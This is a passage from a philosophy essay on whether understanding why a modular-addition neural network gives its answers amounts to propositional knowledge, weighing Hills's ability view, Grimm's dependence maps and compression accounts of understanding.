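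Morita (2024) quotes her definition in full in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. To understand why p, a person must believe p, believe that q is the reason for it, and be able to do six things "in the right sort of circumstances". The table pairs each ability with a task on the modular-addition network. Here p is that the network answers 17 to 60 plus 70, q is the match on the circles, and p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not identical.

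| Ability | Task on the network |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow someone else's explanation of why p | A colleague says that 59 nearly ties with 17 on the circle of frequency 35 but falls behind on the others. See why that is enough for 17 to win. |
| 2. Explain why p in her own words | Tell a visitor who has never heard of a cosine why the network answered 17. |
| 3. Conclude that p from the information that q | Use the five frequencies and the scoring rule to work out that 17 gets the highest score. |
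| 4. Conclude that p′ from the information that q′ | Say what happens to the lead of 17 over 33 when somebody removes frequency 52. |
| 5. Given p, supply the explanation q | Hear only that the network answered 17, and explain this by the circles. |
| 6. Given p′, supply the explanation q′ | A damaged copy makes mistakes, nearly all of them 16 away from the right answer. Say what has gone wrong. |

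The fourth task takes some arithmetic, again assuming that all the circles count equally. With all five circles, 17 scores 5 and 33 scores 2.59. The circle of frequency 52 separates them most, because 33 scores −0.65 there. Without it, 17 scores 4 and 33 scores 3.24, so the lead shrinks from 2.4 to less than 0.8. The network should still answer 17, but much less securely. Removing frequency 14 instead would leave the lead over 33 almost unchanged.

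The sixth task is instead to infer a cause from its symptom. Numbers that are 16 apart lie close together on the circles of frequency 14, 35 and 42. A network with only those three circles would give 17 a score of 3 and 33 a score of 2.90, so a little noise could reverse their order. The damaged copy has therefore probably lost the circles of frequency 41 and 52.

Anybody who can do clock arithmetic could pass the third task by predicting the answer 17, even if they knew nothing about the network's circles. But when somebody removes a circle, a person can't predict how the scores will change from arithmetic alone and has to reason from the mechanism. The fourth and sixth abilities are therefore the most informative about whether a person understands the network.

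Changing the modulus makes the fourth task harder. Suppose a network added modulo 112 with the same five frequencies. On the circle of frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart would land on the same point, because 14 times 8 is 112, one full turn. That circle could not separate 18, now the right answer to 60 plus 70, from 10 or 26. But 41 has no factor in common with 112, so the circle of frequency 41 would still give every number its own point, and the network would still answer 18. The question is easier for other prime moduli. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in networks trained on several of these, so the analyst can put the new modulus in the formula. She still can't tell in advance which frequencies training will select.

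### Knowing why without being able to judge new cases

Hills argues that a person can know why something is so and still lack these abilities. In her charity case, someone knows why it is right to give to charity but cannot judge new cases. She may have learned that people should give because they have plenty and others have very little. She might still have no idea whether the same reason means a person without money should give her time, or whether it applies to a donation to a wealthy museum. Hills concludes that this person knows why it is right to give but does not understand why.

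The hearer, who learned one sentence about the circles from a researcher she trusts, is in the same position. If someone asks why the network answered 17, she can repeat the sentence, which is a passable attempt at the fifth task. But she cannot work out what removing frequency 52 would do.

Hills also points out that people talk about understanding as a matter of degree. A student can partly understand why a bridge collapsed, or understand it better than a classmate, whereas "she partly knows why it collapsed" sounds odd. These degrees are easy to explain if understanding is a set of abilities, because a person can have only some of the abilities, and can have each to a greater or lesser extent. For example, one researcher can say what happens when a circle disappears but not when the modulus changes, while another can say what happens in both cases.

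This evidence from language is weaker than the charity case, because people do say "he knows better than anyone why it collapsed", and Sliwa can explain degrees of understanding as differences in how much a person knows. Both sides therefore expect understanding to come in degrees.

### Ability definitions in AI research

Interpretability researchers who define understanding tend to define it as an ability, usually without mentioning the philosophical dispute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's main groups, defines understanding a network's decision-making process as the ability to use knowledge about its mechanisms either to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing better networks.

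The definition leaves out explaining, which accounts for much of Hills's list. It is also lenient, because the "or" means that an engineer who can use a mechanism to suppress one unwanted behaviour would count as understanding the network's decisions even if she could predict nothing else. But a prediction counts only if it uses knowledge about the mechanism. Someone who predicts the network's answers by doing the addition herself, getting 17 from 60 + 70 modulo 113, for example, is right about every input but does not satisfy the definition.

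Sharkey and colleagues' definition combines knowledge with an ability to use it, so it does not settle whether reductionism is true. A reductionist could say that the understanding is just the knowledge, and that the ability only makes it useful.

Researchers in explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people they affect, have sorted understanding into six groups of abilities: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening on the system, explaining it and designing it. Different people need different abilities. If a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant may need to assess whether her ranking was fair, while the developer needs to know what to change if it wasn't.

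This approach is appealing partly because an experimenter can test whether someone predicts a system's outputs correctly, but cannot observe a state of mind. That is a good reason to measure understanding by abilities, but a weaker reason to think that understanding consists in them. An engineer who loses access to a network can no longer intervene on it, but she understands it as well as before. Hills's phrase about the right sort of circumstances accommodates this case, because the engineer could intervene if she regained access. It also covers a person who cannot explain something aloud because he cannot speak.

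### Using a theory, and having a skill

Henk de Regt connects understanding with the use of theories. According to Stuart's summary in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, de Regt holds that a scientist understands a phenomenon if and only if she has an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and doesn't contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to her if it has qualities that make it easier for her to use. Using a theory takes skill, such as being able to build a model from it.

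On this view, the same theory can be intelligible to one person and not to another. The theory behind the explanation of the modular-addition network is the mathematics of waves and frequencies. The hearer could read the identity for cos(x + y) and check it on a calculator, but the analyst can also build explanations with it. Given a network that multiplies, she may think of replacing the numbers by exponents and searching for waves there. Hills lists what a person who understands can do with an explanation, and de Regt's account suggests that some people can do these things because they know how to get from a general theory to a particular case.

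Stuart thinks "ability" is too broad a word for what understanding requires. Most people can see, but this is no achievement, and someone with perfect eyesight doesn't understand an x-ray any better than someone with slightly blurred sight. A radiologist who can find a tumour in it does understand something. Following the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, Stuart calls the radiologist's ability a skill. A skill is specific to a kind of task, and people learn it by deliberate practice and have some control over when and how they use it.

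A person has what Stuart calls pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully and robustly for her own goals, and deserves credit for having acquired those skills. This differs from understanding why, but Stuart argues that understanding why often depends on it, because grasping an explanation takes skill. He finds a role for skill even in Khalifa's account, which measures understanding by its resemblance to scientific knowledge. Khalifa requires a person to possess the concepts in an explanation, and he says that possessing a concept is being able to use it correctly, for example in drawing inferences.

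Hills could accept most of this, since people have to learn how to say what removing frequency 52 would do. The condition about credit is harder to accept for understanding why. Suppose two people can do all six tasks equally well, but one needed months of practice and the other needed only an afternoon and almost no effort. It would be strange to say that only the first understands why the network answered 17. Stuart does allow for understanding without praise when the task is very simple, such as reading a new traffic sign, but this task isn't simple. Credit seems to matter more for how much we should admire the person than for whether she understands.

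### Does ordinary knowledge already require these abilities?

Sliwa resists the ability view by pointing to further knowledge that someone who understands has. Other reductionists grant that understanding involves abilities but argue that ordinary knowledge does too. If they are right, these abilities are no reason to think that understanding why is more than knowledge.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan made this argument in 2018 with a variant of Pritchard's house fire example. In her version, a father tells his young daughter (a son in Pritchard's version) that the fire started when a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked. Most philosophers in the debate attribute the daughter's lack of understanding to a lack of abilities.

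Sullivan replies that knowledge requires the same kind of cognitive abilities. In Morita's account, Sullivan considers a detective who knows from his sources that a client's wife is having an affair. To know this, he must be able to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. Following an explanation and putting it in one's own words take little more than the ability to comprehend sentences, which anyone who learns a fact from a book also needs. Concluding p from the information q resembles the detective's judgement about his sources.

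Sullivan treats the ability to judge similar cases as a matter of safety, a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge. A person's belief is safe if she would still have got things right had conditions been slightly different. Sullivan thinks it reasonable that someone who knows that the 9-volt batteries caused the fire would also get it right about AA batteries, which would not have started one. (A 9-volt battery has both terminals at the same end, where a bit of metal can easily connect them.)

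Morita thinks that this confuses two abilities. Alice reads in a reliable chemistry textbook that an ammonia molecule is polar because it is shaped like a pyramid. A polar molecule has a slight negative charge on one side and a slight positive charge on the other. Alice has good grounds for trusting the book, so she knows that the shape causes the polarity. She gained this knowledge by using her ability to judge textbooks, which doesn't enable her to infer polarity from shape. If the book also tells her that a water molecule is bent, she may not realize that water is polar too.

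Morita generalises this into a distinction between process and achievement. We judge whether somebody knows something by how she came to believe it, including the abilities she had to use, but we judge whether she understands by what she can do as a result. (Hills accordingly thinks that understanding, unlike knowledge, is compatible with some kinds of luck.) Alice used an ability to gain her knowledge but gained no new ability from it, whereas someone who comes to understand why ammonia is polar gains the ability to judge whether other molecules are polar.

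The reply works against Sullivan's treatment of new cases. The hearer had to judge whether the researcher was trustworthy and did so correctly, but this does not help her predict what the network would do without frequency 52. Meeting the safety condition does not help her either. It requires that she would not easily have been wrong about why the network answered 17, and a trustworthy researcher can ensure that without teaching her anything about altered networks.

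Sullivan's argument does support the narrower conclusion that understanding is not a kind of practical know-how, like knowing how to drive. Morita leaves this open, conceding that the abilities needed for understanding and for knowledge may be of the same general kind even though they are different abilities. But Hills's charity case requires only that someone can know the because-claim and lack the ability needed for understanding, whether or not the two abilities differ in kind.

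### Which what-if questions does knowledge answer?

Xingming Hu's 2019 argument is harder to answer because it directly concerns what-if questions. A child pushes a toy car and says that it is moving because she pushed it, but she has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu says, plausibly, that she then doesn't even know that the push made the car move.

He supports this with the general argument that a person knows something only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives. To know that an animal is a zebra, she must be able to rule out that it is a lion. So to know that the push moved the car, the child must be able to rule out other possible causes, such as her humming. If she can rule out the humming, she can say that the car would have moved without it, which answers a what-if question. On this argument, knowing a cause always brings some of the ability that Hills reserves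 for understanding.

Morita accepts every step, but says that the child could answer these questions because she already understood what a cause is. In his example, two cars collide outside a station while his cat is sitting on his keyboard. He doesn't know what caused the collision, but he knows it would have happened wherever the cat was. So the ability to answer such a question cannot come from knowing the cause.

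Morita also describes what-if questions that a grasp of causation in general does not answer. One is what would happen if an ammonia molecule were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the middle. Alice can know that the molecule's pyramid shape causes its polarity without seeing that a flat one would not be polar, because the pulls of its three bonds would cancel out. In another example, Bob learns in a geology class that typhoons in the northern hemisphere turn counterclockwise because of the direction in which the earth rotates. He can easily say that a typhoon would not turn that way for this reason if the earth stood still. But he may wrongly expect water draining from a bath in the northern hemisphere to follow the same rule, because he does not know that the effect is only pronounced on a very large scale.

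The bath example shows that Hills's fourth ability must include noticing when a case is not similar enough, as well as extending the explanation to cases that are. Someone who expects Llama-3.1-8B to work out months on its circle of 12 makes the same mistake as Bob.

The hearer's position with the network is much like Alice's and Bob's. She can say that the network would still have answered 17 if the researcher had run it on a Tuesday. She might add that it would not have answered 17 without the circles, since that seems to follow from the because-claim. But even this could be wrong, because a network without circles could have memorised this pair from its training examples. She would need to know something about how networks learn to see that possibility, since a general idea of causation doesn't include it.

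Morita quotes Hu as saying he did not claim that knowing a cause is enough for sophisticated understanding. Morita grants that low-level understanding and knowledge of the cause are often interchangeable, and that nobody has drawn a clear line between the easy what-if questions and the deeper ones. Hu and Morita disagree less than it first appears, and Hills's claim about new cases still holds despite Hu's argument, as long as the new cases are not trivial.

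### Could further facts supply the ability?

Morita argues against people who equate understanding why with knowing the cause, and he sets aside reductionists who appeal to additional knowledge. Those reductionists can accept the ammonia case and will say that Alice is missing a fact about how the pulls of the bonds add up, which anyone who can answer the question about the flat triangle knows. Morita stipulates that Bob and Alice read the same textbook with the same background knowledge, and that only Bob can answer the question. He infers that their abilities must have differed before they opened the book, but leaves open how. But by the time Bob has worked out the answer, he knows something that Alice doesn't.

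Hills's defenders can point out that a person who knows a fact still has to apply it. Lewis Carroll made the underlying point in an 1895 story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. It still won't draw the conclusion, and he could go on adding premises for ever. Suppose somebody teaches the hearer the formula for the network's scores and tells her that, to find the effect of removing a frequency, she should subtract its term from every candidate's total. She still has to apply that rule, and a second rule about how to apply it would leave her with the same problem.

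A reductionist can fairly reply that everyone who knows anything can draw simple inferences, so that ability isn't specific to understanding the network. The difference between the hearer and the analyst was that the hearer didn't know the formula and the rule. Once she knows them, she can work out the right lead for 17 over 33 by ordinary reasoning.

This answer seems right for the removal of one frequency, but it is less convincing for the question about modulus 112. The analyst thinks to combine the formula with the fact that 14 times 8 is 112. Many people could know both, and draw any simple inference put to them, without ever thinking to combine them. One could tell the hearer that these two facts belong together, but the same problem would arise with the next question. If the analyst has something besides facts and ordinary reasoning, the best candidate is an ability to pick out the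 relevant facts in cases that nobody has listed.

### Is know-how itself propositional knowledge?

Reductionists can also argue that these abilities are themselves propositional knowledge. Gilbert Ryle persuaded most philosophers in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is an ability and does not consist in knowing facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged this in 2001. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. This is knowledge of a proposition, even if she can express it only by getting on and saying "like this".

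In the case of the network, the analyst knows, of a certain procedure, that it is a way for her to predict the effect of removing a frequency. If cognitive control consists entirely of knowledge of this sort, Hills's six abilities are six pieces of propositional knowledge, and a reductionist can accept her whole list. Sullivan could not use this argument, because she denies that the abilities are know-how. A reductionist therefore has to choose between these two defences.

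One difficulty is that Stanley and Williamson do not think know-how guarantees ability. Their example is a master pianist who loses both arms in an accident and who, they say, still knows how to play the piano although she is no longer able to. If someone can have know-how without the ability, showing that know-how is propositional does not show that the ability is, and Hills defines understanding in terms of abilities. A reductionist could reply that understanding seems to be like the pianist's know-how. An analyst with a high fever can't work out any scores, but nobody would say that she has stopped understanding the network. Hills can again appeal to "the right sort of circumstances", though it is not obvious how much that phrase can cover.

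The greater difficulty is that people can learn the procedure without being able to use it. A professor can learn from books that such-and-such is a way to ski and still be unable to ski. Stanley and Williamson anticipate this and say that someone with know-how must know the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, that she thinks of the way of skiing as a skier does and not just as a reader does.

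It is hard to say what knowing a proposition in the practical way amounts to in the network's case without mentioning the ability again. A student might learn by heart that subtracting a frequency's term from every total is a way for her to predict the effect of removing that frequency, yet be stuck when asked about frequency 52. If she can know that proposition in the practical way and still be stuck, then know-how does not provide what Hills asks for. If being stuck shows that she doesn't know it in the practical way, then practical knowledge includes the ability to deal with new cases, and Hills was right to require that ability. Reductionism would then be true, but only because "propositional knowledge" had come to include an ability that the student did not get by learning the proposition.

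There is also some evidence that people can develop a skill before anyone has made the method explicit. Stuart cites the philosopher Luana Poliseli, who used a four-year study of ecologists and found that this often happened. Stanley and Williamson could say that the ecologists already knew the relevant propositions but could not yet put them into words. That is possible, but those propositions would then be less like the series about 60 plus 70, each of which somebody can write down.

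## The view that understanding is a mental model of how the parts depend on one another

The philosopher Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, agrees with Sliwa that someone who understands why something happened knows its cause. He is also willing to grant Hills that a person can know that one thing happened because of another and still not understand why it happened. He can accept both points because he thinks some knowledge of causes is not knowledge of a proposition.

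In one of Grimm's examples, a father knows that his son has broken out in hives and is struggling to breathe, and that the boy has just eaten peanuts, but he doesn't connect the two. The obvious remedy is for him to learn one more proposition, that the boy is ill because he ate the peanuts. Grimm calls this the propositional model of knowing a cause and finds it in Lewis and Kim. He thinks people can also make the connection in another way, which he explains by comparing it with arithmetic.

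Someone who trusts her calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293, but may not see that it has to be so. Telling her "Necessarily, 207 + 86 = 293" doesn't help, because she can take that on trust too. According to Grimm, who follows Laurence BonJour, she needs to consider the sum itself and see that it could not be anything else. Her knowledge would then be about the numbers and how they are related, and she would assent to a sentence describing this afterwards. BonJour credits the point to Paul Boghossian, who drew from Lewis Carroll's tortoise the lesson that assenting to propositions, however many, does not amount to seeing that a conclusion follows.

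Grimm thinks causes work the same way. The boy whose house burned down can merely assent to the fire chief's sentence about faulty wiring, or he can grasp how the wiring and the fire are related and so see that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm calls this the modal model, because it concerns what could have happened as well as what did.

On Grimm's view, a boy who grasps this much understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. A cook who grasps that the onions are making his eyes water understands why they are watering. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands it better, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if the cook's ignorance of the compounds meant he didn't understand at all, then the chemist's ignorance of the underlying physics would disqualify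 her too.

This is sensible about onions, but it sets a low standard for understanding. Grimm even suspects that nobody can genuinely assent to a because-claim without grasping that changing the cause would change the effect. If he is right, everyone who knows a because-claim has at least minimal understanding, as Sliwa says about the boy and the hearer. Grimm's view differs more clearly from hers when there are many parts to keep track of.

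### A dependence map of the network

In later work, Grimm describes what a person grasps as a kind of map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a diagram of six letters joined by arrows, in which a change to Z changes S, and a change to S changes both X and R. Each letter marks a blank that can take different values, so Grimm calls the map "mobile". He argues that a mind that takes it up properly must be mobile too, able to put a new value in one blank and anticipate which of the others will change and which will not.

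For the modular-addition network, the map begins with the two inputs, a and b. Five arrows lead from each input to its positions on the five circles. On each circle, the positions of a and b together determine how much that circle adds to the score of each of the 113 candidates. Arrows from all five circles meet at each candidate's total score, and the 113 totals determine the answer. No arrow leads from one circle to another. The map leaves out how the network gets from two positions to a contribution, so it doesn't depend on the disputed middle step. The map would need another arrow for a network that uses the pizza method, because the size of a circle's contribution would also depend on how far apart a and b are.

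Suppose a researcher gives the network 60 and 70 but, on the circle of frequency 35, moves a to the place where 61 belongs. She leaves the other four circles alone. Someone with the map can see that only the contributions from the altered circle will change. It will now contribute most to 18, while the other four still contribute most to 17.

She has to put in values to find out which number has the highest total. If the scores follow the clock formula and all the circles count equally, the total for 17 falls from 5 to 3.63. The total for 18 rises only to −0.60, because its scores on most of the other circles are low. The second-highest total is now that of 89, which was 2.02 before the interference. It rises to 3.33 because 89 is right next to 18 on the altered circle. The network should therefore still answer 17, but the gap between the top two totals has shrunk from 2.4 to 0.3.

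A colleague could have told the hearer that the network will still answer 17 after this change. She would believe it, and if the colleague was reliable she would know it. But she would have to be told separately what happens when b moves one place instead of a. The analyst can see from the map that the result will be the same, because on each circle the clock formula depends only on the sum of the two numbers. She can also see that the result might differ in a network that uses the pizza method.

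This resembles Hills's view, since the analyst can answer questions that the hearer can't. But Hills takes the abilities themselves to be the understanding, whereas Grimm thinks they come from what the person has grasped. Grimm's view makes it easier to explain why people who have one of these abilities usually have the rest. Someone who has the map can use it to predict what a change will do, trace a symptom back to its cause and explain the answer to a visitor.

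Jonathan Kvanvig also thinks that understanding depends on grasping connections, but his are connections within a body of information, whereas Grimm's are in the network and would be there even if nobody had ever studied it. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". He is mainly concerned with the understanding of whole subjects, and he argues that propositional knowledge cannot account for it. On his view, the analyst sees how the formula for the scores fits with the fact that a full turn on a circle leads back to the start.

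A reductionist can easily answer Kvanvig, because a person can know that one piece of information explains another. Riaz's "knowing why why" is knowledge of this kind. Grimm's position is harder to reduce to knowledge, because he denies that the analyst's grasp of the network is in the first place a grasp of information about it.

### Understanding and compression

The map is far shorter than a list of everything the analyst can work out from it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that understanding is this kind of compression.

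Daniel Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) describes understanding as a capacity to manipulate a mental representation of the thing understood. His *Understanding as Compression* (2019) adds that understanding also depends on compactness. As Queloz and Beckmann (2026) paraphrase the later definition in *Why We Care About Understanding*, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, which together generate useful information about the phenomenon at a smaller description length. Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down.

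The modular-addition network shows how large the saving can be. It produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs of inputs, or 1,442,897 scores in all. The analyst can closely approximate any of them using a representation that consists of five frequencies and a formula, and a process that is ordinary calculation.

By this definition, the archivist also understands the scores to some degree. His roughly 225,000 weights generate every score exactly and take up less room than 1.4 million numbers of the same precision, so they are a shorter description of the scores. Wilkenfeld can say that the analyst understands the scores much better, because her description is thousands of times shorter still. But a difference in length won't satisfy anyone who thinks the archivist doesn't understand the scores at all.

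Queloz and Beckmann think that compression and understanding are closely linked but not identical. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites the same observations in shorthand. Both have compressed Brahe's records, but only Kepler has advanced our understanding of the planets. An astronomer can use his laws, but not the shorthand, to work out from a few observations where Venus will be next month.

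On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model that preserves its structure well enough to help predict and compress what happens in it. A model that predicts well makes compression possible because nobody needs to store what they can predict. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. They use a standard formula to say when a model M compresses some data D:

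L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D|M) is the length of what one must add to the model to recover the data. For the network's scores, M is the formula with its five frequencies, and L(D|M) is the length of a list of corrections for the roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the scores that the five cosine terms leave out.

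The formula alone isn't enough to distinguish Kepler from the stenographer, since both make the total shorter. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the stenographer also exploits a pattern, because shorthand saves space only if terms recur. But his pattern is in how Brahe wrote, whereas Kepler's is in how planets move. They conclude that we should always ask what the compressed structure is a structure of.

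This question is very useful for networks. Someone can compress the file of weights with a zip program without understanding the network, just as a stenographer can shorten speech without understanding it. The rule for adding modulo 113 is a less obvious case. It compresses all 12,769 answers into one line without error and captures the structure of clock arithmetic, but somebody who knows it may know nothing about the network.

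### Opaque understanding

Queloz and Beckmann sort kinds of understanding by how simple the model is and how well it predicts. They call understanding elegant when the model does well on both counts, as Newton's laws do. A historian's model of why empires fall is simple but predicts only modestly well. Understanding is opaque when the model predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to display or teach. Their examples of opaque understanding are large climate models and many of today's neural networks.

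They think people usually aim for something more elegant because of what they use understanding for. We look for signs of understanding when we decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. A doctor has only a few minutes to show a patient that she is competent, and a teacher has only a term to teach a subject. Both tasks are easier with a few principles that one person can state to another.

The archivist fits the description of opaque understanding rather well. His predictions about the network are perfect, but nobody could learn from him in an afternoon how it works. Queloz and Beckmann might hesitate to say that he understands it, since they think of understanding as a grasp of how parts depend on one another, and he seems to have only a very long list. But a full list of weights includes every dependence in the network. By their measures of depth, his model is more accurate than the analyst's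 and far less compressed. To deny him understanding altogether, they have to explain how a model of the parts differs from an exact record of them, and the amount of compression is not enough to explain that difference.

### Compression as a standard for mechanistic explanations

Interpretability researchers have used the same idea to say which explanations are good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they restrict explanations to compressions that help people understand. They point out that a zip file is also a compression, but it isn't obvious that it gives anyone more understanding than the original file did.

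That would be circular as a definition of understanding, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set a more informative requirement, explanatory faithfulness. An explanation meets it to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's own activations. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. The one-line rule of clock arithmetic is perfectly faithful to the network's behaviour but doesn't describe its layers. An explanation that attributed the clock algorithm to a pizza network would give the right outputs but the wrong intermediate values.

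Researchers then have to balance accuracy against simplicity. A separate correction for each of the 512 units would bring the five-frequency formula closer to the network's actual scores, but it would also make the explanation much longer. Simplicity itself can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits it takes to write down and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and counting entities is especially slippery. The explanation of the modular-addition network mentions five circles, but one could equally count ten waves or 433 units. (Other researchers measure simplicity by how much computation it takes to prove something about the network from the explanation.)

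Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. The formula for the scores is short for someone who knows what a cosine is, but anyone who doesn't will need a page of trigonometry first. The same explanation can therefore be a better compression for one person than for another, which fits the idea that understanding is a state of the person.

But a short explanation doesn't guarantee that its reader has a mental model, since they could memorise the formula and still be unable to use it.

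### Models and abilities

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) divides accounts of understanding into model-based ones, on which understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as its representations, and ability-based ones, on which it consists in what the system can do. The framework was written for questions about machines, but the division applies to people too. It matters when an analyst's mental model doesn't match what she can do with it, because she may then count as understanding on one kind of account but not the other.

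One illustration of this view compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes Newton's formula. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in test performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about how the program works inside will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. An ability theorist can also favour EQUATION, but only by testing times that are not in the table.

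When the analyst is a person, Hills and Grimm can therefore set the same test and interpret it differently. If she correctly predicts the lead of 17 after the interference on one circle, Hills will say that the prediction shows one of the abilities that make up her understanding, while Grimm will count it as evidence of the mental map that produced it.

Chen and colleagues mention a common worry about model-based accounts, that a person might have a model that goes unused. If a scan showed that a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but she regularly misapplied it, we would hesitate to say she understood it. Understanding therefore seems to require some connection between the model and its use. Chen and colleagues allow for hybrid accounts and class Wilkenfeld's as one, since it requires both a representation and the ability to get information from it. Grimm's account looks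 like a hybrid too. He says grasping is a kind of ability, and he expects a person who has grasped how things depend on one another to be able to answer what-if questions.

### Could someone write the model out as propositions?

The dependence map of the modular-addition network becomes a short list of propositions if an equation replaces each group of arrows. For example, one proposition gives each number's position on a circle of frequency k, and another gives that circle's contribution to each candidate. The correct answers to the questions about moving a or b all follow from this list. A reductionist can therefore say that the analyst knows these propositions, and that calling her knowledge a map describes only its format.

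Grimm's argument about what a person grasps doesn't rule this out. John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the representation through which a person understands the object. When a driver reads the fuel gauge and concludes that the tank is half empty, her belief is about the petrol, but it is still a belief in a proposition. Similarly, the analyst's understanding could be about dependences in the network and consist of propositions that describe them. Grimm concedes in a footnote that it might be better to treat our "mental model" of the relationships as the object of understanding, as long as we distinguish representations in the form of models from those in the form of propositions. His position depends on that distinction, but he does little to explain it.

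Khalifa and Sullivan doubt that this kind of understanding requires more than knowing propositions. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if she would have got the colour right had it been different, yet what she knows is a plain proposition. Khalifa adds that scientists already consider alternatives whenever they test an explanation against its rivals, and he calls the abilities involved "especially unspecial". Sullivan's comparison is weakened by the fact that the driver only has to respond to the colour in front of her, whereas the analyst says what would happen in a network that nobody has altered yet. But the driver's case does show that responsiveness to change does not prove that what someone grasps is non-propositional.

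*Compressing Graphs* combines Grimm's emphasis on structure with Wilkenfeld's on compression, and argues that the content of understanding has the format of a graph (points joined by lines) that a person can compress. But people can turn graphs into sentences without losing information. "Z affects S, S affects X and S affects R" contains the same information as a diagram with arrows from Z to S, from S to X and from S to R. So if the graph format is better, the advantage must lie in how people can use it.

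The same content can be much easier to reason with in one format than in another. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a system of logic that replaces "and", "or", "not" and "if" with a single connective, meaning "not both". The system can express everything the usual connectives can, but "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)", and longer arguments become almost impossible to follow. Someone who learned logic only in this notation would find even simple inferences very hard. But both notations express propositions, so a format can make reasoning easier without being non-propositional.

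Grimm could follow BonJour more closely and say that the analyst sees something in the network that no proposition states. It is hard to think what that would be for this network, because the equations seem to settle every question about what would happen to the answer that the map can settle. Tacit models are a more promising case. Queloz and Beckmann say that mental models can be propositions or equations, but also settled habits of perception and inference, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position. An experienced researcher might similarly recognise a pizza network from a plot before she could say what gave it away. But the analyst's model isn't tacit, since she can state all of it on an index card.

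The part of the mental-model view that remains is a claim about how a person organises what she knows. Suppose two students have both learned the equations for the network. One recites them from memory, and the other thinks of them as a single system in which moving a on one circle leaves the other circles unchanged. Reductionists can say that the second student knows more, because she has drawn consequences that the first has not. But perhaps neither has yet considered what happens to 89. If the second student already understands the network better at that point, the difference lies in how her knowledge is organised, and a list of the propositions each student knows would not show it.

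## Could someone know every fact about a network's internals and still not understand it?

In most sciences, people fail to understand things partly because they cannot observe enough. Neuroscientists, for instance, cannot record every cell in a working brain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who study a neural network, by contrast, know its weights exactly, can compute its output for any input and can alter any part of it precisely, yet understanding it "remains elusive". They compare these researchers to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body.

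Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, said much the same about networks that recognise images or play Go. They had a complete description of such networks, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing works. They did feel they grasped the short program that trains the network, which they taught to students. Barez and colleagues still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful, but they too note that one can record every weight and activation, and conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity.

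### An argument from complete facts

A non-reductionist can turn this into an argument with the help of the archivist, who has memorised all of the roughly 225,000 weights in the network that adds modulo 113:

1. The archivist knows every fact about the network's internals.
2. He does not understand why it answered 17 to 60 plus 70.
3. If understanding why consisted in propositional knowledge, anyone who knew every fact about the internals would understand why the network answered 17.
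4. So understanding why does not consist in propositional knowledge.

The archivist has to be imaginary because real researchers store a network's weights in a file, which is not the same as knowing them. Their failure to understand the network therefore doesn't refute reductionism by itself.

The third premise only applies the reductionist's view to this case. The second is plausible but open to dispute. Lillicrap and Kording report a feeling of not grasping, which may be as unreliable as the feeling of having understood. But they also report that they cannot say how a network distinguishes a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and basic operations. Likewise, if somebody asks the archivist why the network's output was 17, he can only recite a calculation with well over a hundred thousand multiplications.

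That leaves the first premise. Whether it is true depends on what a complete record of the network contains.

### The table of sums and the list of weights

The simplest complete record of the network's behaviour is a table of all 12,769 sums with the network's answer to each. Someone who has memorised the table can predict every answer. But the table would be the same for a network that uses the clock method, one that uses the pizza method and one that has memorised every pair. Someone who knows only the table is therefore missing facts about the internals, and reductionists can say that this is why she doesn't understand the network.

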